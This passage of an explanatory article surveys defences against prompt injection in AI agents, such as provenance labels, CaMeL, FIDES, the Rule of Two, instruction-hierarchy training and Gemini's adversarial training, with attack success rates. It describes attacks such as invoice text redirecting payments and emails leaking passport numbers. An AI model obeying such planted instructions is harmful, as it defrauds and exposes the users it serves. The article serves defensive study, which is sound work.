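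Readers can check for some of these problems in published results. The same attacks should sometimes succeed when the defence is off, as they did in the tests of CommandSans, SPILLWAY and tool-result parsing. The agent should also complete most of its tasks when the defence is on, and tool-result parsing does much worse at this than the other two.

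## Provenance: labels, signatures and rules on what data may do

Besides filtering a text by its wording, an application can decide what the text may do based on its provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what has changed it since. For the bookkeeper's invoice, this means establishing whether the PDF came from the supplier, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether anything in it should determine where the money goes. Signatures and logs can help answer the first two questions, but the third needs a rule, because a genuine, unaltered invoice can still be fraudulent.

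### What a signature proves

To use digital signatures, the supplier keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign an invoice, the supplier's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The bookkeeper's software recomputes the hash from the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If the check passes, someone with the private key signed exactly this file.

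A valid signature doesn't show that a file's contents are true, or even that the right person signed it. Many email servers sign outgoing messages automatically using a standard called DKIM, and a related standard, DMARC, checks that the authenticated domain matches the visible sender's address. A criminal can therefore pass both checks by sending from a supplier's account with a stolen password, or by registering a similar-looking domain and signing messages for it. A signed message may also quote hostile text that somebody else wrote.

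Web pages have the same problem. An encrypted connection shows that a page came from a shop's server, but the page can include a review that a stranger posted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may give an agent access to company systems but doesn't establish which actions the agent may take.

### Which parts of the path support signing

| Part of the path | What a signature or similar check can cover | What it leaves open |
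|---|---|---|
| Email | The sending domain and the signed parts of the message | Whether the sender is honest, and who wrote any quoted text |
| Web page | The server, during one connection | Who wrote each part of the page |
| PDF | The file, if the sender signed it | The text that a converter extracts |
| Browser extension | The extension's code | Its edits to the user's sentence |
| Router | The connection on each side | Whether the router changed the request or response |
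| Tool | The connection to the tool's server | Whether the returned data is true, and who wrote it |

Signing is well established for emails, files and software packages, but much less so for later processing of the data. A signature covers only the exact data that was signed, so a supplier's signature on a PDF doesn't cover text extracted from it, even if the conversion is accurate. To extend the protection, the converter would have to sign its output along with a reference to the original file, and each later component would have to do the same. Signing is also lacking for model responses. Liu and colleagues, who studied malicious routers, found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

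Logs can help establish afterwards what happened. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. Whoever runs the log could still rebuild the chain without detection unless somebody else keeps a copy of a recent hash. The log also can't show that an entry was true when the software recorded it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording what agents do and finds that few reported any protection of the records against tampering. It also distinguishes between information that influenced an action and information that supports it. For example, a log might show that a false note in the assistant's memory led to a payment, even though the note was not a good reason to make it.

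### Trust labels and the invoice

Information-flow control is an older idea from computer security that addresses the third question. The software attaches a trust label to every value, and a value derived from several others takes the lowest label among them:

trust(result) = min( trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ) )

The software then checks a rule before each sensitive tool call. In the invoice case, the labels might be:

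| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The request to prepare a payment | The bookkeeper | Trusted |
| Account number on the invoice | The PDF | Untrusted |
| Total on the invoice | The PDF | Untrusted |
| Account number on file | The supplier record | Trusted |

Suppose a rule allows a draft payment to use only a trusted account number. If the assistant tries to use the number from the PDF, the software blocks the call without having to determine whether the PDF looks suspicious.

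The assistant can instead take the number from the supplier record, compare it with the one on the PDF, and stop if they differ. The result depends on the PDF, so it is technically untrusted too, but a dishonest supplier could use it only to delay the payment, not redirect it. The total needs its own rule, such as having to match the original order.

This works only if the supplier record is well protected. If the assistant could update the record from an email, the fraudster would change the record and then send the invoice. A company therefore needs a separate procedure for changing bank details, such as a phone call to a number it already has.

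Labels can also protect secrets by listing who may read each value. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A rule can then stop the assistant from emailing the summary to anyone else, even if an attacker has fooled the model.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines labels with two language models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on a design he proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. For the bookkeeper, the plan might look like this:

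```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
total = ask_quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice)
record = look_up_supplier(supplier_name)
draft_payment(account=record.account, amount=total)
```

The quarantined model reads the invoice, but it has no tools and can only return a value. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and tracks which values came from which others. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) states that each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before a tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels.

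An instruction in the PDF can't add a second payment to this plan, because the privileged model finished the plan before any model read the PDF. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong total. Willison's original design had this weakness, and it would be more serious if the plan also took the account number from the PDF. CaMeL's policies are meant to catch such cases. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The plan above would fail that rule because the total comes from the PDF, even though the recipient is safe.

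CaMeL's design supports strong guarantees, but nobody has proved that the implementation provides them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies several gaps. For example, CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether that change happens, an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret but keeps its public label. CaMeL also retries failed plans outside the part of the program that tracks labels, so an attacker could in principle learn a secret one bit at a time by observing which attempts fail. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer text could also make it trusted.

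In tests, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but also keeps agents from completing many ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), it cut the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 28.3% to 0.4%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 40.4% of its tasks with CaMeL and 87.0% without it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

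Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, with and without its policies. It completed 66.7% of the tasks without them and 37.5% with them, so the policies seem to account for much of the loss in task completion. These percentages come from only 16 tasks, each run three times.

The policies may also contribute less to security than the attack success rates suggest. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop these attacks, so only the other 47 pairs really tested the rules on data.

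CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. On AgentDojo's median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections*. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested it on 17 computer-use tasks, where output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000. Part of that increase may come from allowing the defended agent up to five attempts at each task. The planner also had to write long plans that covered many possible screen states.

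*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests reducing this overhead by reusing plans known to be safe and reading structured data with ordinary code instead of a second model. It reports that this cut token use and delays by up to half in internal tests. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's machine, which would keep private documents away from the company that runs the planner. He worries more about the burden on the people who write the policies and approve the exceptions.

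### FIDES

CaMeL makes its plan before it reads any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which instead keeps the ordinary agent loop, where the model chooses each step as it goes.

When a tool returns data with a lower trust label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the name to another tool, for example to forward an email without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model summarize the data, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable. The planning model can inspect a variable directly, but then the whole context takes the lower label, and the rules may block later tool calls.

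In FIDES, a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted data where it would reject free text. For example, the planning model can use the quarantined model to check whether an email contains a meeting request and limit its output to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but a single bit is too small to hold an instruction. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label so that policies can treat the two kinds differently. An attacker could still cause the wrong answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so those results don't show how well it works.

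The basic rule allows a consequential tool call only if both the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. A less strict version lets untrusted text fill the body of a message but still requires a trusted recipient. Another rule allows the agent to send data only to people who have permission to read it.

Costa and colleagues also proved that this kind of label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Using =ₗ for "looks the same to someone who can see only public data", the property is:

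if *d₁* =ₗ *d₂*, then *g*(*d₁*) =ₗ *g*(*d₂*)

This property requires the same steps to have the same public effects whatever the secrets are. It doesn't cover what people can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If the agent contacts a lawyer after reading a confidential file, an observer might guess what was in the file. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing these leaks would rule out most useful work.

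The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules, and about 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. But both completed far fewer tasks than the unrestricted agent with GPT-4o. Hiding data in variables also requires extra model calls, which Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce.

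With the rules on, testing found no real successful attacks. With the rules off, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding the data did not by itself stop every attack.

The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing which ones attackers will target.

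### Different rules for different arguments

If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page and email the summary to her manager, the page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called PACT that gives each tool argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content. Untrusted data may fill a content argument but not a target.

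PACT also tracks every source that contributed to a value. When it combines two values, the result keeps all the sources of both and takes the lower trust level. This prevents an attacker's account number from becoming trusted after passing through a harmless tool. In a controlled test, turning off tracking between steps reduced the share of attacks that PACT stopped from 100% to 80%.

With perfect labels, PACT made the right decision in all 17 test scenarios. Fan and colleagues also tested simplified versions of CaMeL and FIDES that they had built for the comparison. The CaMeL version allowed only a third of the harmless actions, and the FIDES version missed most of the attacks. The researchers attribute these results to rules that treat a whole tool call as trusted or untrusted. That seems unfair to the original systems, since CaMeL's policies can examine individual arguments and FIDES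 can set a separate rule for a recipient.

The full AgentDojo results are more useful. With the three strongest of the five models tested, PACT completed 38% to 46% of tasks, compared with 29% to 31% for CaMeL and 46% to 60% for an undefended agent. Neither defence let an attack through, but this is weak evidence of security because the undefended agents already resisted 89% to 96% of the attacks.

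Getting the labels right is harder than checking them. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's automatic system assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right source to 77.4%. The checks almost always took less than a third of a millisecond.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats a value with an unknown source as hostile and checks for values that have passed through two or more untrusted retrievals in a row. *ToolFence* (2026) labels each argument in a tool call as coming from the user, a named tool or the model, and gives these labels to a language model that approves or denies the call. That language model is instructed to deny the call when unsure, but unlike a fixed rule, it can be persuaded or make a mistake.

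### Authorising actions separately

An agent often discovers what it needs to do while working. If a user asks it to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent has to search to learn the file's name. The search results might also contain a request to send a copy to somebody else. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes between filling in the details of an authorised task and adding to the task. Its system, SARA, lets outside text suggest an action but requires separate authorisation before the agent carries it out.

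SARA uses a model in a separate context to identify actions that a tool output suggests, and records where they came from. When the agent later proposes an action with outside effects, SARA checks whether the user's request and the results of earlier authorised steps support it. An account number from a suspicious email doesn't gain authority by reappearing in later tool outputs. Across four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded. These checks depend partly on a model's judgement, so they don't offer the kind of guarantee that a fixed rule can.

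*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request before any outside text can influence the list. It then checks the agent's actions against this list, including which tool supplied each important value.

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a CaMeL plan before any of it runs. It can enforce rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL's own policies can't easily express. For the bookkeeper, one such rule could require a second approver to accept a large payment before the assistant releases it. If a plan could break a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planner a sequence of steps that would break it and prompts it for a new plan. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

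### Labelling text when a tool decodes it

Labels can also go missing because of when the software assigns them. An instruction hidden in an image becomes text only when a tool decodes it, so a system that labels only ordinary text from tools could miss it. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) propose labelling the output of every decoding tool as untrusted as soon as the tool produces it. These tools include optical character recognition, so the rule would apply to text read from a scanned invoice.

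In this design, the software that handles all MCP tool calls signs each label with a secret key that the agents never receive, so they can't forge a label or change one unnoticed. A compromised agent could still present a valid label that belongs to a different, trusted value. The software therefore keeps its own record of what has entered each context and checks it before any critical call.

The researchers tested 24 attacks hidden in images. All of them succeeded without a defence, 62.5% got past a keyword filter, and none got past the signed labels. A simpler system with unsigned labels worked equally well until the labels passed through a compromised agent. The signed-label defence was so strict that it also blocked a third of the legitimate tasks. The blocked tasks all succeeded once the researchers added an audited way to mark some data as trusted, but the system's security then depends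 on who may mark data as trusted and how carefully they do it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule for developers who can't track every value. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
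- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should have human supervision or another reliable check. The bookkeeper's assistant has all three because it reads the supplier's PDF, uses the accounting system and creates draft payments, so under the rule a person should approve the payment. A tool that only read the invoice and reported the total to her would have fewer of these properties and could work without supervision.

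The rule is crude, but it is easy to apply because it depends on what the agent can do rather than on what each document contains. Willison supported the rule but objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. A Meta researcher replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, and Meta changed the label on combinations of two properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

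### Summaries and pages with several authors

When a model summarises ten documents, software can't easily tell which of them influenced each sentence. FIDES cautiously gives the model's answer the lowest label of anything in its context. If the bookkeeper's assistant reads nine internal records and one supplier email, the whole summary is labelled untrusted. In a long session, almost everything can end up untrusted, which is partly why FIDES hides data in variables.

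Software can instead try to match each value in the answer to its source. This works for an account number that the model copied exactly, but not for a paraphrase. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that identifies the documents that mattered most to the answer and regenerates it from those alone. If the method chose the documents correctly, the new answer can have a higher label.

The most dangerous mistake is to save a summary in the assistant's memory without its provenance label, because a false summary would then look like the assistant's own knowledge.

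Pages with several authors create a similar problem. A shop's page may contain the owner's returns policy and a stranger's review, and an email may include replies from five people. Labelling the whole page as untrusted is safe, but the assistant then can't rely on the returns policy either. FIDES can label individual fields, which helps if the website keeps reviews in a separate field, but not much if an email thread arrives as one block of text.

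### When the user delegates the decision

Some users ask an assistant to carry out the instructions in a document. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, a user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. A strict rule blocks the payment even when the file is genuine, because the payment details come from an untrusted source.

Garby and colleagues built an agent that can make an exception before it reads the file, based only on the user's request. They provide a computer-checked proof that its label tracking lets untrusted data affect trusted values only through such explicit exceptions. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on. With two other models, removing the exceptions lowered the rate from 75% to 62.5% and from 65% to 54%.

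Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request, and the agent followed the file, as the user had asked. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case, and SARA also excludes users who tell an agent to follow any instructions it finds. When a user gives a document authority over the agent, a defense based on labels can't remove that authority without refusing the task. The company could still limit the damage by allowing payments only to accounts already in its records.

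### False answers that trigger no tool call

CaMeL and FIDES check their rules before tool calls, so they don't stop an attacker who only wants to change the assistant's answer. A hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary. The assistant would show it to the bookkeeper without breaking any rule, and she might then make the wrong payment herself.

Costa and colleagues found some attacks of this kind in their AgentDojo results and did not count them as violations. That is consistent with what FIDES guarantees, but it means that a result of "no successful attacks" does not rule out false answers. An application could at least keep the label on the answer and tell the bookkeeper that the answer relies on the supplier's email, though she would still have to decide whether to believe it.

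### A compromised component that assigns the labels

All these systems have to trust whatever assigns the labels. FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the user's message is genuine, and FIDES assumes the same of the tool descriptions. If a malicious extension adds a sentence to the bookkeeper's request, the sentence gets the same label as her own words. CaMeL would then write a plan that includes the attacker's instruction and carry it out with the user's authority.

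A dishonest router could cause a similar failure when it returns the model's response to the application. FIDES treats a tool call as trusted if the model wrote it with only trusted data in its context. If the router replaced the account number in that call, the application would label the new number as trusted. A signature from the model provider would reveal the change if the application checked it before assigning labels. A rule that compares the account number with the supplier record would also catch the change, because it doesn't rely on the label.

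## Training models to give less authority to outside text

CaMeL and FIDES enforce their rules in ordinary software outside the model. Developers also train the model so that a command in a supplier's PDF has less influence on it than a command from the bookkeeper. This training protects users of applications that have no labels or policies, and covers written answers as well as tool calls. But it only makes the model less likely to obey the PDF, whereas a fixed rule can block an action.

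### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy as a training method in 2024. It ranks messages by role. OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. Lower-ranked messages can still add compatible requests, so the bookkeeper can ask for a short answer even if the developer said nothing about length.

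Training examples show the model both situations. For the invoice assistant, they might look like this:

| Situation | Instructions in the context | Response that training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible requests | The developer asks for formal English, and the bookkeeper asks for two sentences | Two sentences of formal English |
| User against developer | The developer requires a second approver, and the bookkeeper asks to skip that step | A draft payment that still needs the second approver |
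| Outside text against user | The bookkeeper asks for a summary of an email, and the email tells the assistant to forward her inbox | The summary alone |

Wallace and colleagues generated many of these examples automatically. When the instructions were compatible, they split one request into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer the request as a whole. When the instructions conflicted, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked instruction.

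Supervised fine-tuning makes these target answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a higher reward when it follows the higher-ranked instruction and still does the legitimate part of the task. The compatible examples matter because a model trained only on conflicts could score well by ignoring every user request that goes beyond the system prompt.

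This training concerns who may give instructions, so it doesn't help against planted false facts.

### Spotlighting, StruQ and SecAlign

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, works without retraining the model. The application marks outside text, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. The marks show the text's source throughout the passage, whereas a role tag appears only at its beginning and end. The method still depends on the model following the instruction about the marks.

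StruQ and SecAlign, both by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, retrain the model to use two channels, one for instructions and one for data, instead of several ranks of authority. StruQ separates the channels with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of them from the data so that an outsider can't forge a boundary. It then trains the model on examples where the data contains a planted instruction and the correct response is to ignore it.

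SecAlign also shows the model the wrong answer. Each training example has an input *x* with a planted instruction, a good answer *y⁺* that does what the user asked, and a bad answer *y⁻* that does what the attacker asked. Let *P* be the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and *P₀* the probability before this training. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log σ( β log[ *P*(*y⁺*|*x*) / *P₀*(*y⁺*|*x*) ] − β log[ *P*(*y⁻*|*x*) / *P₀*(*y⁻*|*x*) ] )

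Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. When training starts, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the good answer and halving that of the bad one would reduce the loss to about 0.22. The model therefore learns both to produce the answer the user wants and to avoid the one the attacker wants.

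A strict separation of instructions and data is simpler than a hierarchy, but less flexible. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to follow the steps in a supplier's setup guide, the steps are in the data channel, where the model has learned to ignore instructions.

In the original tests, spotlighting reduced attack success from over 50% to under 2%, and SecAlign kept it below 10% even for attacks stronger than those in its training data. Later tests were much less favourable. Spotlighting stopped few of the attacks in AgentDyn, and adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues mostly succeeded against a set of defences that included spotlighting, StruQ and a later version of SecAlign.

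### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked its own models and used the successful attacks as training data. It reports two scenarios in detail. A user asks Gemini to summarise her last email or a calendar invitation, and an attacker uses text in it to try to make the model send him private information, such as her passport number. The attack counts as successful only if the model makes a valid tool call containing the right information.

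The attacker doesn't know the private information or the rest of the conversation in advance. Three automated attackers therefore searched for a single text that would work across many conversations, and the researchers tested the best text on 500 new examples. Two of the attackers, TAP and Actor Critic, write ordinary language, while Beam Search adds a string of random tokens. At least one of the three succeeded in more than 70% of examples in every setting against Gemini 2.0 without defences. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

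Shi and colleagues then tried eight defences that required no retraining. Spotlighting, rewording the retrieved text, and showing the model examples of attacks helped only slightly, even against attacks prepared for an undefended model. A warning not to reveal private information worked much better when it came after the retrieved text. The researchers attribute much of the difference to position, because the examples had come before that text. But a product can't always use this warning, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

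When the attackers could adapt to each defence, they did at least as well as they had without adapting in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. In the other eight they did worse, possibly because the defence gave their search misleading feedback. An attack text found on the undefended model could still work against the defended one, so a failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is strong.

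To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers built a dataset in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations with different tools, user requests and kinds of private information.
2. They used the automated attackers to produce thousands of texts that made the model obey the outsider.
3. They ran the model again with the warning in place and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A second model, which saw the user's request and the response but not the outside text, helped remove responses that still followed the attacker.

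They then fine-tuned the model on each attacked conversation with its safe response, and added reinforcement learning. The safe responses came from the model itself, so they were close to how it normally writes, which reduced the risk that training would make it worse at other work.

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results test whether the model learned something more general. These are the success rates when the attackers adapted to each model:

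| Tool and attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but most of that drop came from attacks that used random tokens. TAP's attacks, which use ordinary language, still succeeded almost every time with the calendar. The bookkeeper's supplier would presumably use ordinary language too, since random tokens would look odd to anyone who opened the invoice.

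The results were far more reassuring on a fixed test of 1,799 prompts with attacks prepared for Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used five tools that were absent from the training data. Shi and colleagues say they would have drawn the wrong conclusion if they had run only this test.

Gemini 2.5 was also more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The researchers think its greater capability probably made it easier to attack with ordinary language, in which case the training helped more than the table suggests. They found no noticeable loss of general ability. The model scored as well as other top models on a public leaderboard, but that doesn't show how the same model would have scored without the training.

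### Untrusted text in a mock tool result

Most developers can't retrain a commercial model, but they can choose which role to give untrusted text. If a model has learned to give tool outputs the least authority, developers might protect an application by presenting untrusted text as tool output. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this idea and found that it did not broadly help.

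The researchers used seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judges of other people's answers. The models marked answers to school maths problems as right or wrong, scored answers out of ten, or chose the better of two. The attacker tried to get a good verdict for a worthless answer by searching for one piece of text that would work on every question. In each search, another language model had seven rounds to improve the text. The researchers ran 18 searches for each combination of model and prompt layout.

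On the maths task, putting the answer in a mock tool result usually made attacks more successful. For GPT-5.4, the best quarter of the searches produced attack texts that succeeded at least 97% of the time with the mock tool. That figure was 0% when the answer stayed in the user message and the system message warned the model not to trust it. Adding a warning to the mock tool version only reduced the figure to 86%. On the other two tasks, the results varied by model, and the mock tool didn't reliably protect any model.

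The researchers suggest that models learn during training to treat tools as a source of facts. A search engine or calculator is often more reliable than the user, even though it has no authority to give orders. Many of the successful attacks included a claim that somebody had already checked the answer, and a model may be more likely to believe this claim in a tool result. If so, marking text as a tool result to reduce its authority can also raise its credibility.

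This could matter for the bookkeeper, because an accounting tool might return a supplier's note that its new account number has been verified. But the study tested judges, not agents, and the attacks' success rate varied widely between searches. Most of the models also answered without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched on, the mock tool no longer increased the success rate, though attacks on that version still succeeded 27% of the time. They did not search for new attacks suited to a reasoning model.

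The SecAlign paper had reported a more encouraging result for a similar layout, with an attack success rate of 1% on GPT-4o-mini. It used a fairly simple, unoptimised attack and did not test models as judges.

### Published results for newer models

OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI says it used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as in some of its largest post-training runs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI has used earlier versions in training since GPT-5.3, and that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several messages and limited at attacks that use images. The first weakness matters for agents that keep earlier tool outputs in their context, and the second for agents that work from screenshots.

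OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks per query in an internal GPT-Red test, up from 96.23%. It scored 99.99% on the instruction hierarchy test, which covers users who try to override the system or developer. The attacker in the tests is closely related to the one used in training, so these large improvements may overstate how well the model resists other attackers.

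An outside test by the security company Gray Swan gave a higher failure rate. It used 1,810 attacks from the company's contests in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks predate Astra's release, so the test doesn't measure how well attacks adapted to Astra would work.

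In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026, attack success depended heavily on the kind of work and software through which the attack arrived. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

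| Model and test | Surface | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | Coding, tools and computer use | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Constrained coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
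| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google | Email tool | One text, chosen after 2,160 practice queries | Off | 53.6% |

These tests used different attacks and counted attempts differently, so the table can't show which company's model is safest. The Claude and Gemini figures are also for models that their makers have since replaced. In the Opus tests, safeguards helped, but attackers who could keep trying still got through more than half the time.

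### How small risks add up

A 0.21% failure rate, the figure implied by OpenAI's internal test, sounds negligible. Suppose a fraudster sends the bookkeeper's assistant one hostile email every working day for a year, or 250 emails, and each has a 0.21% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of the next, the probability of at least one success is:

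1 − (1 − 0.0021)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.41

The fraudster would have about a 41% chance of getting at least one email through.

Real attempts are not independent, and for Opus 4.6 this makes a large difference. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed about 79% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard. If an attack could never work in a fifth of the scenarios, the average success rate could not exceed 80%, regardless of the number of attempts.

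A criminal can also spread the attempts over many victims. Sending one email to each of 10,000 companies, with an average success rate of 0.21%, would produce 21 successes on average. This is true even if the outcomes aren't independent, and the criminal doesn't need to know which companies are vulnerable.

### When the attacker changes a trusted message

Shi and colleagues' threat model assumes that the attacker can plant text in outside data but can't edit the user's prompt. Training against indirect injection depends on it. A malicious extension violates this assumption by changing the bookkeeper's sentence before it leaves her browser, and a router can also rewrite the developer's instructions.

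Suppose that on Monday the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay a supplier's new account. On Tuesday she asks only for a summary, but an extension changes her message to exactly Monday's request. If the rest of the context is also the same, the model receives identical tokens on both days, so no training can make it obey on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, except by chance. Training it to refuse the forged request would also make it refuse the genuine one.

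Stricter training can even help the attacker here, because the model follows text in the role it was trained to give authority, as with the forged system messages that Kaya and colleagues tested. A router could also remove the marks that spotlighting adds, or move a supplier's text from a tool message to a user message.

Asking for confirmation gives the user another chance to notice tampering. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to pause before consequential actions, under a policy that the deployed agent receives as instructions. In simulated workplaces designed to invite mistakes, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. But a router that can rewrite those instructions could delete the policy, and an extension could change the account number in the confirmation shown to the bookkeeper. Approving the payment in her bank's own app on her phone would protect her better,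 because the app gets the account number from the bank rather than from the assistant's web page.
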